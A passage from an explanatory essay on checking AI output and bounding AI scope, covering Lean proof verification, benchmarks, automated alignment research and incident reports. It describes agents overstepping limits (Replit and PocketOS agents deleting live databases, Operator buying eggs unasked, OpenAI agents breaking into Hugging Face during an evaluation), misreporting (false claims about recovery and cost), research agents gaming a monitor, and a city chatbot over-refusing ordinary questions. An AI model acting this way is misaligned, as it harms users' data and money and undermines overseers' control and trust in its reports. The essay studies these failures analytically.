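- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers in other languages, accepted the exported proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran some of these checks. One checker took about 3 minutes to accept the whole proof and another took about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Sutherland found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it doesn't assume what it is meant to prove.

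A version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, appeared on 25 November. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo also confirmed it with computer checks. The shorter version adds little certainty, but it gives mathematicians a better chance of learning why the hypothesis is true, which the kernel's check can't show.

### What the check leaves to people

The kernel doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people intended. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement, name it "TheRiemannHypothesis" and prove it, even though it states something else.

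An honest mistake can have the same effect. Suppose the retailer asks a model to write payment software and prove that no automatic refund exceeds 5,000, meaning 5,000 cents ($50). If the software records amounts in dollars, the proof can be correct and the agent can still refund $5,000.

This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described Mathlib's formal statement before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof.

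Vetting statements takes more work when there are many of them. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the startup Axiom Math used AI agents to translate the Stacks Project, a mathematical reference work of about 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. The code is about as long as the Riemann proof, but it contains a library of definitions and theorems. Later work will build on those definitions, so a slightly wrong definition could mislead people even if every proof is valid.

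The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers. It relied on a kernel bug that allowed a file to prove any statement, including false ones. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers as saying they pushed a fix one hour after receiving the report. A few days earlier they had fixed a different kernel bug, which Lean's release notes (2026) credit to Patrick Hulin and the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

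Running several checkers helps, but less against an author who looks for a weakness in each one than against honest mistakes. If two checkers each had an independent 1% chance of accepting a particular honest mistake, both would accept it only once in 10,000 times. This calculation doesn't apply to deliberate exploits. An independent checker called nanoda didn't share the kernel's July bug, but Lean's notes on the fix (2026) describe how Kumar wrote a single proof that exploited both that bug and a separate one in nanoda.

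A capable misaligned model could do this too, and Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. Building someone else's Lean code can run harmful programs on the computer checking it. For high-risk cases, the manual recommends building the code in a sandbox and checking an exported copy of the proof outside it. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked an exported copy of the Riemann proof. Two of their checkers come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

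### Laboratory tests of proteins

Most checks outside mathematics make some mistakes even when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose a system produces 1,000 results, of which 100 are good:

| Check | Good results accepted | Bad results accepted | Share of accepted results that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts half of the good results and none of the bad | 50 | 0 | 100% |
| Accepts 90% of the good and 5% of the bad | 90 | 45 | 67% |
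| Accepts 60% of the good and 40% of the bad | 60 | 360 | 14% |

The first check rejects half of the good results, but it is the only one whose accepted results people can use without checking them again. A check that sometimes accepts bad results does more damage when most of the system's results are bad, because more of them get through.

Biologists use laboratory tests to filter what AI systems produce. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a protein shape it predicts. Biologists can use these scores to decide which predictions to rely on when planning experiments, and they can measure the real shape in a laboratory when the details matter.

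OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates. Laboratory tests of proteins based on the designs found evidence of binding to five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's summary of a news report in *Nature*.

A refund agent that was wrong 89% of the time would be useless, but a protein design that doesn't bind costs only the price of the test. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 26 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. Some targets are probably harder than others, so the number of tests needed would vary.

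A binding test shows only whether a protein binds to its target. A protein that binds may still be toxic or break down too quickly to be a useful medicine, and finding out requires further tests in animals and people. The laboratory also has to make a protein before testing it. That is fine for a candidate medicine under ordinary precautions, but if a design could be dangerous in itself, someone has to assess it before anyone makes it.

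### Tests and reviewers in software

Programmers check AI-written code by running tests and reading the changes. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark for coding models, takes real problems from open-source projects and uses tests to decide whether a model has solved them. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

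A test can fail a correct program by checking for something the instructions never specified, such as the exact message "refund refused" when the program displays "refund declined". Tests can also miss errors, so a refund program that passes every test on one-item orders may still miscalculate a two-item order.

Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to measure something closer to what projects need. It grades a model's changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the code. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 49.1%.

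At that rate, about half the changes would be unacceptable in a project that accepted everything. If a maintainer needs half an hour to review a change, the project spends about an hour of review for each change it merges, and writing a small repair by hand may be quicker. A maintainer who skims to save time could end up approving almost everything, as reviewers of AI agents in companies sometimes do.

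Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* raises the possibility that models will write millions of lines of code too complicated for people to understand. The Riemann proof is also too long to read, but it only has to prove one statement, which experts agreed on beforehand. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for a program to do what its users want.

Programmers can prove narrower properties, such as that a program always recovers a compressed file correctly, but a proof covers only the parts of the system that it describes. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) reports that automated testing of lean-zip, a file-compression program with proofs of correctness in Lean, found bugs outside the proofs. One was in Lean's own supporting software, where a specially made 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write beyond the memory set aside for it. Ordinary testing is therefore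 still useful after a proof.

### Automated research on measurable failures

Restricted AI systems might help solve the limitations that resolve-first supporters want solved before wider deployment. An experiment from August 2026 roughly indicates how much AI can do with the easily checked subtasks that Mateusz would allow.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied ten failures that public benchmarks can measure. They include deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open model with between 2 and 7 billion parameters. Each agent repeated the same cycle for up to 48 hours:

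1. It read a survey of earlier research and the results the other agents had posted.
2. It proposed a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using benchmark data.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate evaluator scored the trained model and rejected it if its general abilities had become significantly worse.

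The agents therefore also worked in a tightly bounded scope. Each method was scored on how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Raising honesty from 40% to 70%, for instance, would close half the gap. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another scored zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single flawed test.

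The leading method for each of the ten failures also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the trained models did better than the originals in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods were scored with a random error of three points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. So the tests on unseen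 material are better evidence that the methods work than the comparison with people is.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Other agents copied the format of a benchmark into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. However, the monitor ran on the same model as the agents, and Chen and colleagues say that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

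In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for a much stronger model, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The alignment test covered only the same ten failures.

These results suggest that developers could soon reduce some known failures quickly and cheaply. The retailer would get a model that hallucinates less, and people who want failures fixed before deployment might have a shorter wait. But a benchmark is a weaker check than a proof. A model that has learned to produce what graders reward might improve on a deception benchmark without becoming more honest elsewhere. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that made o3 follow its grader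 more closely.

### Judging research that is hard to check

Many questions in safety research have no benchmark, so someone has to judge which proposals are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make this judgment. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence and where the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

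Another researcher would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing.

The model chose correctly more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If these were among the 92, it chose correctly in only about four of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that in such pairs models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question. This fault may be fixable, and they think future models could close the gap with people.

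When Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November, two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. With so few pairs, the differences could be due to luck, but progress in other areas had clearly not produced a large improvement on this benchmark.

The benchmark also has no independent standard for which proposal is better. It measures agreement with experts, who agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the confidence filter. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

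*IdeaTaste* (2026) found a similar weakness by another method. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals, which six models wrote from the literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts rated the ideas without knowing which came from AI, and the AI proposals trailed the human papers most in expected success. The experts gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the models had not found good directions that people had overlooked.

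Poor judgement about which ideas to test matters less when many can be tested. In Chen and colleagues' study, starting the agents from a human researcher's idea made no difference to their results. If 2% of a model's ideas work, testing 150 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, but testing three gives a chance of about 6%. A study of how agents behave over several days of work might allow only a few attempts, so the researcher has to choose well at the start.

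Some research results can't be decisively tested, such as an argument that a new model isn't hiding its goals. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research of this kind can contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if the agents aren't sabotaging the work. Researchers who find no solution at least know that they have failed, but an undetected error would give them false confidence, which might lead them to deploy a dangerous model.

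For the resolve-first position, this means AI is likely to help least with the questions that most justify waiting. It can help reduce deception on a benchmark, but it can't yet provide a dependable way to show that a capable model has no hidden goals. Chen and colleagues also warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. If so, a developer that automates alignment and capability research equally could see capability outpace alignment, unless it deliberately slows its capability research.

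## Reported failures at the edges of a scope

Most of what the public knows about AI systems breaking their limits comes from case reports, such as a customer's social media posts, a journalist's test or a company's explanation of a failure. One case can prove that a failure is possible, and the details often show how it arose. Rabanser and colleagues cite three well-known cases, involving Replit, Operator and a New York City chatbot, as a reason to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

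Case reports don't show how often a failure happens, and people rarely report failures that a limit contained. Suppose that agents at 100 companies each try to delete a live database. At 90 of the companies, the agent lacks permission and nothing happens. The other ten lose data, and three of them say so publicly. Readers see three reports of lost data and none about the 90 attempts that permissions blocked.

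### Instructions without permissions

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers create software by describing what they want. He had declared a "code and action freeze", meaning the agent should change nothing. According to SaaStr, his own company, he warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

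The freeze relied only on Lemkin's typed instructions to the agent. The app used a single database for both development and live data, and the agent had write access, so it could delete live data whatever Lemkin typed. SaaStr says it had never imagined that development and live data shared a database. The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the deleted data, but he recovered it himself.

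Fortune also repeats the agent's explanation that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible explanation for a mistake even if that explanation is false. The shared database is much better evidence, since engineers can inspect it.

Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, improving its recovery tools and announcing a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the development database carry over when a user publishes the app. Replit warns the user about changes that could remove data and waits for approval, but a user who approves without reading the warning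 could still lose data. The 2025 changes protected the data without making the agent any better at following instructions, and SaaStr noted that they didn't truly enforce a code freeze.

A similar deletion happened in spring 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups with one command, causing a 30-hour outage.

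In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of the incident. Railway hosted the database. The agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's computer. Railway offered tokens limited to one project, but this one gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed database deletions by 48 hours, while the older interface that the agent used carried them out at once. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to that interface, a change it announced on 1 May (Railway, 2026).

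An agent's action-space therefore includes whatever it can do with any password it finds, as well as the tools its operator chose. The retailer's refund cap would be useless if the agent could open a file containing the login for the shop's bank account. With a delay like Railway's, nobody needs to predict which deletions will be mistakes. But someone has to notice the mistake within two days, and the method doesn't work for actions such as sending an email.

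OpenAI relied partly on training to make Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf, ask for confirmation before it completed a purchase or sent an email. The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that on 607 test tasks, the model asked in an average of 92% of the cases that required it. In an earlier test without safeguards, the model made 13 errors on 100 typical tasks. Five were possibly severe or hard to reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

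The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) reports that, about two weeks after Operator's release, the journalist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Fowler had logged Operator in to the delivery service Instacart, where he had saved a credit card, and then walked away from his computer. Operator bought the eggs without asking. They cost $31.43 with fees and a tip, although Operator reported a total of $19.68.

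Based on OpenAI's own test, Operator was likely to buy something for some user without asking first. If it independently misses 8% of the confirmations it should request, a user who makes ten purchases has a 57% chance that at least one will go through without a confirmation request. The egg purchase barely changes that estimate, but it shows that a weakness measured in testing also appeared in ordinary use.

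OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous requests. Operator already had a firmer limit, "watch mode", which pauses it on certain sensitive websites, such as email services, when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page. Watch mode on Instacart would probably have stopped the purchase, because Fowler had left his computer, and a prepaid card with $10 on it would also have stopped it.

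### General models in narrow public roles

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in autumn 2023, had the narrow role of answering business owners' questions about city rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts 2024 tests by its reporters and the local newsroom THE CITY, in which the chatbot gave advice that would have been illegal to follow. It said that businesses could take a cut of their workers' tips and refuse cash, and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers.

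All of these questions were within or close to the chatbot's scope. Restricting a model's topics limits which questions it answers but does not ensure that the answers are right. A narrow topic can also be harder than a broad one if the correct answer depends on local law, because a general model's training data probably contains far more about business in other places.

*Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (The Markup, 2024) reports that the city kept the chatbot running. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and argued that it needed real-world experience to improve. The city corrected some answers, appeared to restrict the questions further, and added a disclaimer telling users not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. With the disclaimer, the city promised less, but business owners had come to the chatbot for advice about the rules.

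In March 2025, the city widened the chatbot's scope to government services in general without having solved its accuracy problems. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot now also refused questions it should have answered. When asked about rubbish collection or business licences, it sometimes replied that it knew only about New York City government topics. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old", so people who write imperfect English may have received worse service.

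The city and its auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked. The technology office claimed over 95% accuracy, while the auditors counted every question users asked in August 2025 and put accuracy between 84.8% and 92.7%. They also disagreed about how to measure negative feedback. In July and August, users asked more than 2,200 questions, but only 70 people gave a rating, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported that 71% of ratings were negative, whereas the office preferred to divide the negative ratings by all questions, which gives about 2%.

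Both figures measure satisfaction rather than error rates, and a shop owner may be quite happy with confident but unlawful advice. Dissatisfied people are probably more likely to leave a rating, so 71% probably overstates dissatisfaction, while the office's method counts everyone who said nothing as satisfied.

The chatbot never left its test phase. Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who took office in 2026, called it "functionally unusable" and listed cutting it as a budget saving. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

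Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, began with much tighter limits. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), university researchers wrote its answers in advance, arranged them in a decision tree and tested the system in a clinical trial. From February 2022, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, offered it to website visitors at risk of an eating disorder, but not to people deemed to have one. The company Cass ran the software.

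Later that year, Cass added a generative feature that could write new answers. Cass's chief executive said that NEDA's contract covered the change, while NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had informed the association and it would have refused (Michigan Public, *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice*, 2023). In May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa. It suggested losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. NEDA took Tessa offline within 24 hours of receiving her screenshots.

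This is a clear example of scope creep through a supplier's update. The trial had tested a system with fixed answers, but visitors were now using a system with the same name that could write its own. A change control plan like those medical device makers use could have required new tests before the update.

The generative feature may not have been the only problem. In October 2022, another specialist complained that Tessa had recommended "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones. Cass said this recommendation came from the prewritten script, but the researchers denied writing it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that even the version the researchers studied was not truly rule-based, because it included a proprietary AI algorithm. Tessa replied "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" to a user who had written of hating their appearance and having no friends.

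Tessa's case report includes a failure rate, which is unusual. NEDA told VentureBeat that 0.1% of more than 25,000 messages, or about 25, were "off messaging". They were sent during a surge of traffic that NEDA blamed partly on people trying to trick the chatbot. If a conversation contains 20 of the chatbot's messages and the bad ones occur at random, about 2% of conversations would include one. A shop might accept that rate, but it is much harder to accept when users are at risk of a serious illness. The 0.1% figure came from an organisation under heavy criticism, and it omits any harmful messages that nobody recognised.

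Developers in this field have mostly stayed with prewritten answers since then. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, a 2025 trial of another eating-disorder chatbot, attributes this to the medical risks and the publicity around cases like Tessa. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (2026) reports high satisfaction among survey respondents who used a rule-based chatbot. Satisfaction doesn't prove safety, and a scripted chatbot can still respond badly to someone in distress. But it can't make up diet advice, and experts can read every answer before the chatbot is released.

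### Scopes that widened or came into dispute

Developers also widen scopes deliberately. From April 2026, Anthropic restricted who could access Claude Mythos Preview. On 9 June, in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it announced the general release of Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Unlike Tessa's supplier, Anthropic announced the change and added a new limit when it removed the old one. The new limit is harder to enforce, because outsiders couldn't use the model at all under the April arrangement, but since June the safeguards have had to recognise each dangerous request. Safeguards that caught 99.9% of 100,000 such requests would still miss 100.

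The restriction may have been useful only briefly anyway. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was less clear how much better the model was at finding them. If that estimate is right, other developers would have had similar models by the end of the year, and the restriction could only give defenders a head start.

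Anthropic and the US defence department disagreed over who sets the scope of Claude's military use. The company let the military use Claude but excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). S&P Global reports that the Pentagon argued it could not let a private company dictate how it uses such tools in a national security emergency.

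On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to bar its contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic and allowed six months to switch to another supplier (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. In August, she ruled that the government could not impose such penalties on Anthropic mainly for criticising its views (Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

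The dispute continued after the ruling. In September, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Anthropic has also challenged a second designation, made under a different law, in another court. AI Directory reports that this court declined to pause that designation, reasoning that a pause could force the military to keep working with an "unwanted vendor" during a conflict.

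Lin's decisions protect Anthropic's freedom to criticise the government, but not its two limits. In March, the judge said the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products (DW). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. A supplier's limits bind a customer only while the customer wants its product, and a large customer can usually find another. If Congress wanted to exclude these two uses, it could pass a law binding every supplier. The dispute was over what a contract should permit, so it is evidence of pressure on a scope, not of model failure.

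The US-Israeli war on Iran began the day after Hegseth's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike during the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

Press reports citing US officials blame the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei says that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

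If a person did make the final decision, it matters how much time and information that person had. A pace of a thousand targets in 24 hours doesn't by itself show that the approvals were a formality. It averages one target every 86 seconds, but 20 teams working in parallel would have nearly half an hour for each, and planners may have reviewed many of the targets before the war.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, the problem would be different. A reviewer who sees the same old record as the software can't learn from it that a building is now a school, even by reading carefully. The reviewer would need an independent source, such as a recent photograph. Until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the software, the data or the people failed, or whether the AI did anything outside its intended role.

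### Agents that recognised a limit

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Großmann notes that METR called this a "misalignment incident". Under recent definitions that Großmann cites, any unauthorised behaviour counts as misalignment, whether or not it causes harm. The label would therefore probably also cover the Replit deletion and the egg purchase.

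People who want alignment resolved first see the incident as different in kind because at least one agent correctly identified the limit and continued anyway. Operator may have misread a request to find eggs as a request to buy them. Clearer instructions might prevent an error like that, but they wouldn't help with an agent that already understands the limit. Narrower permissions could still stop such an agent, at least until it became capable enough to get around them.

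Replit's agent, Operator, Tessa and the New York chatbot all failed after deployment, so a better deployment scope could have helped. OpenAI's agents were still being evaluated, and developers need evaluations to decide what scope a model should have. The OpenAI incident is therefore stronger evidence for restricting the building and testing of more capable models than for withdrawing a refund agent.

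Supporters of bounded systems can reply that a test environment needs enforced limits too, and that these were inadequate. The break-in does not show that stronger limits would have failed. The two sides disagree about whether developers can keep strengthening containment as fast as agents improve at escaping it, and a single incident provides very little evidence on that question.
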